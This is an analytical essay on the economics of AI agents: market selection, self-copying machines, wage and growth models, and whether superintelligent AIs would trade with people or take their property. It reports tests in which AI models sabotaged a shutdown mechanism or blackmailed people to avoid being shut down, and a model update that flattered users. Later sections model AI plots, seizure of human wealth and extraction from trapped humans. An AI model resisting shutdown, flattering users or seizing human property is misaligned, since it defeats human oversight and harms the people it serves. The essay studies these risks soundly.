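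An economist can therefore predict how an industry will respond to a change even if no firm in it responds. Suppose wages rise and no firm changes how many workers it uses. Firms that already use fewer workers per machine now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive, and the industry as a whole uses less labour.

Milton Friedman took the argument further in 1953, claiming that natural selection helps to justify the assumption that firms maximise profit (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). On this view, a firm that sets its prices by habit or guesswork will last only if its results are close to those of a profit-maximiser, so economists can treat the survivors as if they maximised profit.

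Alchian had made a weaker claim, that a firm survives if it makes some profit. For that, it only has to outperform its actual competitors, even if they all perform poorly. Competition also selects only from what firms have tried, which may not include the best option. Stephen Enke replied in 1951 that under strong competition, only firms close to the best possible result earn enough to stay in business in the long run.

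AI agents might bring markets closer to Friedman's version. The owner of a pricing agent could try 10,000 variants and copy the best one exactly, whereas people can only roughly imitate a successful rival. But Alchian thought rough imitation was useful because copying mistakes are sometimes improvements. The owner would also have trouble telling skill from luck. If each variant has a 50% chance of beating the market in any month, about ten of the 10,000 will beat it ten months in a row by luck alone.

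Profit and survival can conflict. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms whose owners want the most valuable stream of dividends. These owners withdraw any cash above a certain level, and a long enough run of losses will use up what is left. A firm that hoards cash pays its owners less but lasts longer. The most profitable way to run a firm also depends on prices, and so on what its competitors do, which changes as some of them grow. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

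### Betting on a coin

Selection is easier to follow among investors. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) uses a market with two possible outcomes in each round. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. One kind of ticket pays €1 for heads, and another pays €1 for tails. Two investors start with €100 each and bet everything in every round. One judges the odds accurately and puts 60% of its money on heads and 40% on tails, while the other splits its money 50/50.

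Together they spend €110 on heads and €90 on tails. The winning tickets share the whole €200, so a heads ticket costs 55 cents and a tails ticket 45 cents. If the coin lands heads, the accurate investor has €109 and the other €91. If it lands tails, they have €89 and €111. Each head therefore raises the accurate investor's wealth relative to the other's by 20%, and each tail lowers it by 20%. The average change per round, in logarithms, is

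0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02

After 100 rounds with 60 heads, the accurate investor is about 7.5 times as rich as the 50/50 investor (1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰). The price of a heads ticket has risen to about 59 cents, close to the true odds, although neither investor has learned anything. The chance that luck puts the 50/50 investor ahead is 18% after 100 rounds, but less than one in a thousand after 1,000.

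An investor who knows the odds can still go broke. One who only wants the highest expected wealth would put everything on heads, since a ticket that costs 55 cents pays 60 cents on average, and would lose everything the first time the coin landed tails. This investor has correct beliefs and is rational in the modest sense, but the market favours investors whose wealth grows fastest in the long run, rather than those who maximise expected wealth.

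If nobody knows the true odds, selection can also make prices worse. Suppose one investor splits their money 75/25 between heads and tails, and the other splits it 50/50. At first a heads ticket costs 62.5 cents, which is nearly right. But 50% is closer to the truth than 75% by the measure that determines how fast wealth grows, so the 50/50 investor gradually gains almost all the money and the price drifts down to 50 cents.

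### Patience and missing markets

Sandroni (2000) proved in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide range of economies with complete markets, where traders can buy and sell claims on every possible future event. Survival in these economies depends only on a trader's beliefs and patience, not on their attitude to risk, as long as traders are wary enough of ruin never to stake everything on one outcome.

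Mistaken traders can lose out by selling what they would own in the future that actually occurs. For example, a trader might be sure that a coin is fair when it actually lands heads 60% of the time. She is then certain that heads will come up half the time in the long run, so she will sell everything she would own in a future where it comes up 60% of the time. When that future occurs, she has nothing left.

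The condition about patience matters a good deal. *The Market Organism* gives each trader a survival index:

ln δ − D

Here δ is the weight the trader gives to the next round, and D measures how far its beliefs are from the true odds. Only traders with the highest index can survive. In the coin market, an investor with logarithmic utility spends a share 1 − δ of its wealth each round and bets the rest. Suppose the accurate investor spends 5% and the 50/50 investor spends 2%. Their indices are −0.051 and −0.040, so the investor with the wrong beliefs ends up with nearly all the wealth.

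An AI agent doesn't need to spend money on food or retirement. If its owner leaves the profits in its account, it could grow richer than human investors who forecast better but live off their returns. So even if AIs accumulated most of the wealth, economists couldn't conclude that they had the most accurate beliefs, because the AIs might just have spent the least.

When markets are incomplete, meaning that traders can't buy claims on every possible event, accurate traders can end up with almost none of the wealth even if everyone is equally patient. Suppose optimists push the price of a stock so high that someone who knows its true value sees little point in saving. Spending more now is her best choice, but her fraction of total wealth shrinks while the optimists keep investing. Real markets are incomplete, and markets among superintelligent traders would be too, because even they couldn't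 buy claims on inventions that nobody has thought of.

The proofs also assume that the economy's total resources stay below some limit. Blume and Easley note that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly, so the theorems may not apply to an economy that doubles every month, like the one Hanson described.

Markets can also favour traders who consider fewer possibilities. Blume and Easley found that, among traders who learn from experience and don't rule out the truth from the start, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate do better. They also describe a 2005 model in which some traders pay for information and those who don't also survive. An agent that spends little on research might therefore survive in competition with a superintelligence that spends heavily on it, at least where prices reveal much of what the research found.

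### Machines that make machines

These theorems take the traders as given, but people build AI agents, increasingly with help from AIs. Competition might therefore favour AIs that get more copies of themselves made.

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy in which machines produce everything. A machine uses electricity to make consumer goods and new machines, and then wears out. People decide how much electricity it gets, so they can always unplug it. But its software determines how many new machines it builds before it starts making consumer goods, and the software copies itself onto every new machine.

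Suppose the economy has 100 units of electricity per year, and a machine that gets e units produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output. People get the most consumer goods if they run 100 machines on one unit of electricity each. Each machine then makes two units of output a year. One is a new machine to replace it and the other is a consumer good, so people get 100 consumer goods a year.

Suppose a copying error creates a machine that makes 1.1 machines and 0.9 goods. If buyers can read its software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for its copies. A unit of electricity costs €1, so the faulty machine turns €1 of electricity into €0.90 of goods and some worthless machines. Its owner unplugs it, and the fault disappears. But if every type of machine sells for the same price, the owner loses nothing by running a faulty one, and the fault spreads even though everyone can see it.

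If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. The faulty type grows 10% faster per generation than the rest, so even if it starts as one machine in a thousand, it outnumbers the others after 73 generations. As the number of machines rises, each gets less electricity, until each can make only one new machine to replace itself. In this example, that happens at 300 machines, which then make no consumer goods. This would happen even if the machines were neither hostile nor intelligent.

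Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies in between, where buyers can observe roughly how many machines each machine has made. Suppose their readings can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and large errors are rarer than small ones (a triangular distribution). A normal machine never gives a reading above 1.1, so buyers can scrap all the copies made by any machine that does. The growth of a faulty type is then

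copies per machine × chance of a normal reading

A machine that makes 1.05 copies is detected 12.5% of the time. Its type shrinks by about 8% per generation, because 1.05 × 0.875 is about 0.92. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected 0.5% of the time, and its type grows by about 0.5% per generation. Halving a fault halves its advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough fault always spreads.

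More accurate readings don't prevent this unless they are perfect. Ely and Szentes conclude that in the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

### What would break this result

The theorem doesn't cover how long the economy takes to get there. If the reading errors in the example were ten times smaller, the fastest-spreading fault would grow by only about 0.005% per generation. Starting from one machine in a thousand, it would take about 140,000 generations to become the majority instead of 1,400, so people would have a long time to notice that they were getting fewer goods.

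In the model, noticing wouldn't help them, because they can't change the software. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If engineers could install a clean copy on each new machine, a fault would last for only one generation and couldn't build up.

The buyers also judge each machine by only a single reading of its maker's output. If they pooled 1,000 readings from the same family of machines, the typical error would fall from about 0.04 to about 0.001, and they could detect a 1% excess. They would still miss smaller faults, but those would spread more slowly. Pooling would require a record of which machines are related, which is another use for the registration of AI agents that Hadfield and Koh propose.

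Ely and Szentes make the more technical assumption that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size, so errors close to the maximum are very rare. If instead all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would be detectable 5% of the time. Buyers could then keep the economy efficient by scrapping every suspicious machine, because the 5% loss would outweigh the machine's 1% advantage.

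The result is best read as a warning about relying on prices alone, because the model contains no regulator, no liability for faulty machines and no firm that sells a guarantee.

### The ascended economy

The blogger Scott Alexander described a similar future informally in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on Slate Star Codex. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. To raise profits, it replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. An automated fund buys the company's shares, and the batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials. If every company changed in this way, the economy could keep growing without serving anyone.

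Alexander himself raised the obvious objection that every chain of customers should end with a person, because the first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on. The same should be true of shareholders. He thought that people could drop out of the chain only by accident, for example if each company served its customer slightly badly. If every company in a chain of 100 did 99% of what its customer wanted, only about 37% of the work at the far end would serve the person.

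Another possible accident is a closed loop. One company makes mining robots out of steel, and another uses the robots to mine iron for more steel. Neither needs a human customer, but Alexander couldn't see why anyone would pay to set up such a loop.

A reader objected that the economy can change only as fast as people put AIs in charge. Even if most people lost their jobs, the owners of the first AIs would be extremely rich and would still want things. This is a good reason to expect human demand to last for some time, but it assumes that the owners keep control of what their companies make. People in Ely and Szentes's economy do not keep that control.

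In their model, a single accident could also grow into a whole economy if nobody stopped it. A loop that turns each tonne of steel into 1.1 tonnes grows by 10% per cycle for as long as it can get the land and energy it needs, while one that produces only 0.9 tonnes runs down by itself. Alexander doubted that things would get that far because he expected superintelligence to transform the world first.

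### Who decides which AIs to copy?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would give AIs the drives of evolved animals, including self-preservation, dominance and gathering resources. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich find this unconvincing as it stands, arguing that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more someone directs it from above. Boudry also discussed the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

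At present, people do much of the selecting. Developers decide which version of a model to release, customers decide which one to pay for, and governments can ban a product. An AI that spent its customers' money on making copies of itself would soon lose those customers. Similarly, farmers have bred cows for milk and docility, and cows are numerous because people find them useful. Hanson expects employers to select ems in a similar way, by copying the most willing workers. But people can select only for traits they notice, and the owners of the weaker agents in Anthropic's office market didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse prices.

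There is little direct evidence so far about which traits competition favours in AI products, but one episode suggests that users' immediate approval can favour flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company had added a training signal based on users' ratings, and people who tried the update in early tests seemed to like it. After public criticism, OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A company with less to lose from bad publicity might have kept the update.

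Begin and colleagues found that selection by human approval can also make the errors of a model's copies more similar. Individual customers have little reason to avoid such a model, because the harm falls on markets that rely on many independent judgements.

AIs can also show a drive for self-preservation that customers didn't ask for. Hadfield and Koh cite 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for turning it off, and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These tests don't show that such behaviour helps a product sell, but they suggest that it can arise without competition for survival. Competition could then spread it if people stopped deciding which systems to copy.

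People might gradually let AIs choose which other AIs get used. Suppose a company's purchasing agent slightly favours services that run on its own model. That model then gains customers without serving anyone better. The company could check for this bias by hiding which model each supplier uses and seeing whether the agent's choices change.

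## What happens to wages and growth when workers can be copied?

Whichever AI agents competition favours, their owners can copy them much faster than people can raise and train new workers. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) announced a first model of how this would affect wages. He set out a full version in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He wanted to explain how machines could raise wages for centuries and then start to lower them.

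### First complements, then substitutes

In Hanson's model, doing one job better makes the other jobs more valuable. If a computer does a firm's accounts cheaply, the firm can deliver more goods and needs more drivers. So better computers raise human wages as long as computers do only a few jobs. But a computer that can drive competes with drivers. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs.

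Suppose a computer that can do one person's job costs $100,000, and computer prices halve every two years, as Hanson assumed. A firm that borrows the money at 10% and sells the computer a year later pays $10,000 in interest and loses about $29,000 on the resale. A year of this work therefore costs about $39,000, ignoring electricity, and the firm won't pay a person more than that for the same work. Two years later the limit is $19,500. Owners keep adding machines as long as each earns more than it costs, so wages fall with computer prices, possibly below what a person needs to live on.

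The same change speeds up growth. In Hanson's simplest version, the economy's steady growth rate is

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, h that of the human population, and p the rate at which computer prices fall. The other letters measure how strongly output depends on human labour (α), computers (γ) and other capital (β). Hanson set a at 1%, h at 1.5%, α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. If computer prices halve every two years, p is about 35%, and the model's economy grows by 4.3% a year, doubling every 16 years.

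Once machines can do all human work, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ. Falling computer prices then affect a much larger part of production, and slow human population growth no longer limits the labour supply. Growth rises to 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. The number of machine workers grows even faster than output, so consumption per machine worker keeps falling. People could still become much richer if they kept a fixed share of the capital.

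Hanson defended these figures with his earlier projection from historical growth rates, which gave a median date of around 2025 for when the economy would start doubling every one or two years. This has not happened, though he had warned that the date was very uncertain.

### Comparative advantage, worked twice

A common reply, based on comparative advantage, is that people will always have some work worth doing, even if AIs are better at everything. Whether comparative advantage protects wages depends on how easily owners can add AIs.

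Suppose first that the number of AI hours is fixed. In an hour, an AI can write 10 reports or make 100 designs, while a person can write one report or make one design. The AI gives up 10 designs for each report it writes, while the person gives up only one. If the person writes a report, the AI can use the six minutes it saves to make 10 more designs. The AI's owner therefore gains by trading fewer than 10 designs for the report, and the person gains by accepting more than one. If AI time rents for $300 an hour, those six minutes are worth $30, so the person can earn up to $30 an hour.

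Now suppose anyone can run another copy of the AI for $0.50 an hour. Competition between owners lowers the rent to $0.50. Each copy writes 10 reports an hour, so a report costs $0.05, and a person who writes one report an hour earns $0.05 an hour.

The theorem still holds. The person does better writing reports than making designs, which now sell for half a cent each. An hour's pay buys 10 designs, as many as the best bargain in the first case. But people also need food and housing, and $0.05 an hour won't cover those unless they become extraordinarily cheap too.

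Hanson's model generalizes this result. The human wage equals the machine wage times the number of machines needed to match one person, measured in the job where people and machines cost the same for the same work. In the example, that is $0.50 × 1/10, or $0.05 an hour. To earn $15 an hour, a person would need a job in which they can do the work of 30 copies. If people can outperform machines only by a limited amount in any job, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

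The change could be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, machines go from doing a quarter of all types of job to doing three quarters in four years. The example assumes that the human advantage differs by a factor of three between the jobs at those two points and that output per person grows by 22% a year.

Copies of an AI need chips to run, so the supply of AI working hours is limited but can grow as computing capacity grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If demand for AI work grew faster than that, AI time would stay expensive, and people could earn well by doing work that saves some of it. But at this rate capacity would grow nearly 400-fold in five years, and demand would have to grow even more.

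### What could keep wages up

Frictions help human workers for a while. If an AI report costs $0.05 but the client has to spend $2 checking it, a person whose report the client trusts without checking can charge up to $2.05. Laws that require a human signature have a similar effect. The benefit lasts until AIs become reliable enough to need less checking, or until the law changes.

Scarce energy and land can raise workers' wages without making them better off. Suppose an AI worker writes ten reports an hour and a person writes one. If electricity shortages raise the cost of running the AI worker to $5 an hour, a report costs $0.50 and the person's wage rises tenfold. But people also need energy and land. If the land that feeds one person could instead power 20 AI workers, they could write 200 reports an hour, and their owner could outbid the person for the land. The landowner would then grow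 rich, while the person may be able to buy less food than before, despite the higher wage.

A taste for human service could help much more. Hanson considered an economy in which people want some services only from other people, perhaps for status, and human labour keeps a weight of 0.05 in production. The economy still doubles every 27 months, and wages rise with output per person, by almost 30% a year under his formula. Wages grow this fast only if customers keep spending the same share of their growing incomes on human service, even when a machine offers something similar for almost nothing.

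### *The Age of Em*

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson applied this reasoning to ems, which are software emulations of human brains. In his scenario, the economy doubles every month, while em wages fall to near subsistence, which for an em means the cost of computing, energy and cooling. Humans can no longer earn wages, but most live comfortably on their investments, far from the em cities. Ems work most of the time, though Hanson thought they need not suffer hunger, sickness or pain.

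That last prediction would mean 4,096-fold growth in a year. Hanson gave two reasons for it. First, some 3D printers could make about half of their own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Second, the farming economy had grown much faster than the foraging economy, and the industrial economy much faster again. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

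Bryan Caplan published ten objections to the book on Econlib in June 2016. He called its growth forecast the "single craziest claim". He argued that there are hundreds of possible bottlenecks, including natural resources, any crucial task that ems do badly, and even zoning. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

The printer example supports Caplan more than Hanson, because the result depends on the parts the printer can't make. If one of them takes a year to obtain, each copy takes at least a year. Recent events also support Caplan's remark about zoning. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But Caplan gives no model for his own, much lower figure, and people tend to invest in removing bottlenecks when doing so is very profitable.

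Several of Caplan's other objections concern what ems would be like. Hanson often reasons that ems will behave as people do, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan thought employers would choose humble workaholics who resemble robots more than ordinary people. He also asked why employers wouldn't threaten ems with pain. Hanson had pointed out that employers today rarely do this, but Caplan replied that free workers would quit if threatened, whereas Stalin's scientists couldn't. These two objections are in tension, because an employer who can copy the world's most willing worker has less need for threats.

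Caplan also complained that the book has very little about biological humans, and that it is odd to call them "marginalized" if they own most of the wealth. He doubted that humans would keep that wealth if ems were as human as Hanson assumed. Ems would live through millennia, or roughly 100 generations, in one human year, so even a 0.5% chance per generation that they seize human property adds up to about 40% in a year. He didn't expect this to happen, because he thought employers would select for docility.

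When a reader asked what such an economy would produce, Hanson answered that it would mostly make what ems need to subsist, such as computers, energy, cooling and communications. Doubling output would therefore mean many more ems, with little or no improvement in how each one lives.

### When progress speeds up progress

Hanson's 45% assumes that computer prices keep falling at the same rate however many machines work on improving computers. Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important effect. In 2008 he proposed a rival model in which the researchers run on the computers they are improving:

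dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

We can read y as the amount of research done so far, measured in researchers' own time, and e^y as the speed of the computers. For human researchers, y grows by one year every calendar year, so computers improve exponentially. Researchers who run on the computers think faster as the computers speed up, so y grows at a rate of e^y. The constant C is the date at which the formula reaches infinity.

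If human researchers would double computer speed every two years, the first doubling now takes about 17 months, the next about 9, and the one after that about 4. Infinitely many doublings would take under three years in total. Yudkowsky expected the equation to hold only for as long as computers would otherwise have kept improving exponentially, so he didn't claim that speed would become infinite.

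His model has no factories, investors or wages. It also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling instead needs twice as much research as the last, the researchers are also twice as fast by then, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is steady. If each needs three times as much, progress slows. If each needs one and a half times as much, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.

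Hanson's own model can produce a similar explosion in a variant where technology improves with production experience. The growth rate is then extremely sensitive to the weight of human labour. When that weight drops from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, steady growth is impossible and the economy keeps accelerating. Hanson kept his main model simpler so that nobody could blame its dramatic results on an unusual assumption. Since a change of 0.01 makes this much difference, the exact figures from such models deserve little trust.

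### Why forecasts differ so much

At the other extreme, Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated the effect of AI on productivity over ten years. For small changes, an economy's gain is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on them. He took 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, as exposed to AI. From a study of computer vision, he assumed that using AI would be profitable in 23% of those. Experiments suggested labour savings of 27%, which he converted into total cost savings of 14.4%. This gives

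20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

Acemoglu first estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. By that estimate, GDP would rise by about 1% in ten years. He then lowered the estimated productivity gain to 0.53%, because the experiments he relied on had used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He also mentions a forecast by Korinek and Suh in which GDP doubles.

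Larger inputs to Acemoglu's formula wouldn't close this gap alone. The formula would give a gain of 2.9% if AI were profitable in all the exposed tasks, and 14.4% if every task were exposed. Even the larger gain would happen only once, and growth would then return to normal.

In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel get much faster growth by assuming that capital can do the work of people. Today a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so adding capital brings diminishing returns. It also raises wages, because workers become scarce relative to capital. If robots can use the hammers, each extra robot remains useful. Suppose €100 of robots produces €50 of output a year and the owners reinvest 40% of it. The stock of robots then grows by 20% a year, with no new technology. An invention that raises output to €60 permanently increases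 growth to 24%, so repeated inventions can keep raising the growth rate.

In that world almost all income goes to the owners of capital. Trammell notes that wages could still be very high in absolute terms. For example, if output grew 1,000-fold while labour's share fell from 60% to 0.6%, total wages would rise tenfold. In Hanson's model, wages fall because machine workers keep getting cheaper relative to other goods.

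The four models differ in a few assumptions:

| | Work AI can do | Can AI workers multiply? | Does AI speed up research? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5% of tasks | No | No | GDP about 1% higher after ten years |
| Hanson, main model | All human work | Yes | No | Growth of 45% a year |
| Trammell | Nearly everything people value | Yes | Not required | Growth can keep accelerating |
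| Yudkowsky | Computer research | Not modelled | Yes | Infinite speed within three years |

Economists disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether AI helps to produce new knowledge and whether capital can replace labour in nearly every task. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl 2026) traces the disagreement to the first. Acemoglu left out AI's effects on science because he thought large scientific advances unlikely within ten years. But Hanson gets growth of 45% a year without any AI research, so the first assumption can't explain the whole disagreement. Acemoglu and Trammell don't contradict each other on the second, because Acemoglu is forecasting the next decade and Trammell makes no claim about when full automation will arrive.

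So far, businesses report effects closer to those Acemoglu predicts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three. The survey provides little evidence about Trammell's scenario, because none of these firms had AI that could do all their work.

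Models in which a few tasks resist automation fall between the extremes. If a product needs 50 minutes of work that AI can do and 10 minutes that it can't, even infinitely fast AI makes production only six times as fast. Ryu's *Impact of AI on Science Part2 Beyond Productivity Debate* reports that a 2026 model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which emphasises such "weak links", predicts 4% more output by 2040 and 19% more by 2060 than without the acceleration.

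### Is the feedback loop strong enough yet?

The newest models are attempts to measure the feedback that Yudkowsky assumed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an epidemic. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the growing difficulty of research. The number could pass 1 before anyone noticed progress speeding up, and progress could be fast while the number was still below 1.

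In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add a second loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. This result assumes full automation of software research, which no company has achieved.

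Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the numbers of human researchers and chips stay the same. Their condition for this is

return to research × extra research per unit of capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

For the first term, they estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on research both triple each year, so the ratio is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and put the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7.

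The best available evidence suggests that productivity rises by about 9% for each point a model's score increases. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, while studies in early 2025 had found no clear benefit. Claude's score rose by 16 points over the same period, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but is getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

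Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% exceeds it. But they think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point. So even the conclusion that the threshold lies ahead depends on figures that AI companies could measure but mostly haven't published.

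Passing the threshold also might not speed up the whole economy. AI could become very good at improving algorithms, where it can quickly check whether a change worked, without becoming much better at messier work. If AI made software much cheaper but couldn't care for patients, people might spend much of the money they saved on nursing. Nurses' wages would then rise for the same reason drivers' wages do in the first stage of Hanson's model, and keep rising until machines could do the nursing too.

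## Would far more capable AIs trade with people or take from them?

Once machines can do the nursing too, most people will have to live on what they own. In Hanson's model, they could live comfortably. If their savings grew as fast as the model's economy, at 45% a year, $10,000 would become about $410,000 in ten years. But if there were a 10% chance each year of someone taking the savings, the owner would have only a 35% chance of still having them after ten years.

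Most economic models assume that property is secure. Kulveit objected that a property right is often just a row in a database, and that it has value only while someone is able and willing to enforce it. If superintelligences become much more powerful than people, whether property stays secure could matter more to people than how fast the economy grows.

### One law for people and AIs

In *Prefer law to values* (2009), Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't have many skills to sell, he wrote, so they look for low prices, people they like and neighbours who won't rob them. Sharing their neighbours' values matters much less. He thought people could have a long and prosperous future among robots with strange values, as long as the robots used the same law with people as among themselves.

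Many readers worried that the robots would kill everyone. Hanson replied the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, by asking why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. One reason he gave is that blond people might be next, and nobody knows where the killing would end. Another is that short people have tall friends. He added that violence is more common between groups that live apart.

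Katja Grace, who had doubted Hanson's view, worked out the reasoning in more detail in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. She described law as a commitment by a very large group to side with anyone who is attacked. To break it, a plotter has to win over a majority, and anyone the plotter approaches might report the plot. Among 100 equally powerful AIs, a plotter needs 50 others to join. If each of those 50 has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, there is only an 8% chance that none will.

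A successful plot would also set a precedent. Suppose people own 10% of all wealth and AIs own the rest. If the AIs divide up the people's share, each becomes about 11% richer. But if doing so creates a more than 10% chance that an AI will later lose everything the same way, that AI would do better to leave people alone. If people own only 1%, a risk above 1% is enough to deter it. On this reasoning, people might be safer with a small share of a very rich economy than with a large one.

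Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, doubts that AIs would form a single group against people. More capable models cost more to run, so he expects owners to use AIs that are only as capable as each task requires, and some may be no smarter than people. If the most productive agents wanted to rob the rest, the split could just as well be between workers and property owners as between AIs and people. Barnett also thinks that quadrillions of AIs might find it hard to coordinate, however intelligent they are. He doesn't expect people to stay in charge, but he expects AIs to enforce laws that developed from ours.

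In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes a similar argument about Alaska. The other 49 states could change the constitution to take all of its wealth, which he estimates at roughly $1 trillion, and they would easily win a war. He accepts that they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. It is hard to know how much each reason contributes, because there is no comparable case in which the other states don't care about the people they could take from.

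### Taking a share or taking everything

These arguments hold only if there are many AIs that have reason to fear one another. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would happen without a law that binds the AIs. In his model, a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc that people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. If people can punish theft, and lose less by punishing it than they lose from the theft itself, the AI buys. Thompson then considers three cases in which the AI is too strong to punish.

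In the first, people can flee to a rival AI. If the local AI steals everything, they move part of their zinc production to the rival's territory and never come back. So the local AI may prefer to take a smaller amount each year, which Thompson calls skimming. This works only if the rival takes less and the AIs don't collude. It also protects only what people can move, which excludes zinc deposits.

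In the second case, a single AI has trapped everyone. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an interest in its prosperity. Suppose people would mine 100 tonnes of zinc a year if they could keep it all, but mine one tonne less for every percentage point the AI takes. If the AI takes half, they mine 50 tonnes and it gets 25. It would get only 24 by taking 40% or 60%, so 50% is its best rate.

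It could also seize all 50 tonnes at once. After that, people would see little point in mining, and the AI might get only 5 tonnes a year. Let T be what it gets each year from the tax, S what it gets from the seizure, and s what it can take in each later year. With δ as the weight on next year relative to this one, the tax is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

and the seizure is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

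The tax is worth at least as much if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

Here that means δ must be at least 25/45, or about 0.56. If δ is 0.9, the tax is worth 250 tonnes and the seizure 95, but if δ is 0.5, the tax is worth 50 and the seizure 55. The same condition applies when people can flee, where T is what the AI skims and s is what it can still take after they have left.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. But a backup doesn't guarantee that it will still control the zinc next year. If an AI has a discount factor δ of 0.95 and a 45% chance each year of losing power to a newer system, it should use a δ of about 0.52 instead, which makes seizure the better choice in this example. AI companies now replace their models often, so even an AI that could run forever could have little reason to plan ahead.

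Even a patient AI doesn't trade with people in two cases. In the first, Thompson assumes that it gains less from buying zinc than from the little it could steal after people have fled or given up. In the example, people mine half as much as before and keep only 25 tonnes. The second case is slavery, which he accepts that the same reasoning covers. A patient AI would feed and educate its slaves and give them medical care if that increased what it could extract from them.

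### Payment in advance

In Thompson's third case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people, so it has no reason to protect their future output. He adapts Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. In the model, people produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay first and wait for people to mine it.

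Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to the AI, net of its price, while ignoring people and doing something else is worth 8, and robbing people who own almost nothing is worth 2. If waiting reduces the value of the zinc by 10%, the AI gets 9 from trade, so it pays in advance. If waiting reduces it by 30%, the AI would get only 7, so it leaves people alone. Even an AI with a single chance will therefore trade only if it is patient enough to wait for delivery.

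Thompson calls this the bleakest of his cases, but by his own ranking people do better here than under the tax. If the AI trades with them, they get their best possible result, and if it ignores them, they keep what they produce. They do better because he now lets them decide how much to produce, which he didn't in the second case, but an AI that could force people to work wouldn't have to pay them.

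The result also depends on other choices Thompson makes. In the first two cases, he ranks stealing from people who have fled or given up above trade, but in this one he ranks stealing from people who produce very little below trade. With the earlier ranking, the AI would take what little there was and never pay. He also assumes that people gain the same amount from the payment whether or not they then mine. Real miners could avoid the work by breaking their promise, so they would keep it only if they feared losing more in the AI's retaliation. And the game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the AI can't take its payment back.

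### When property is worth more without its owners

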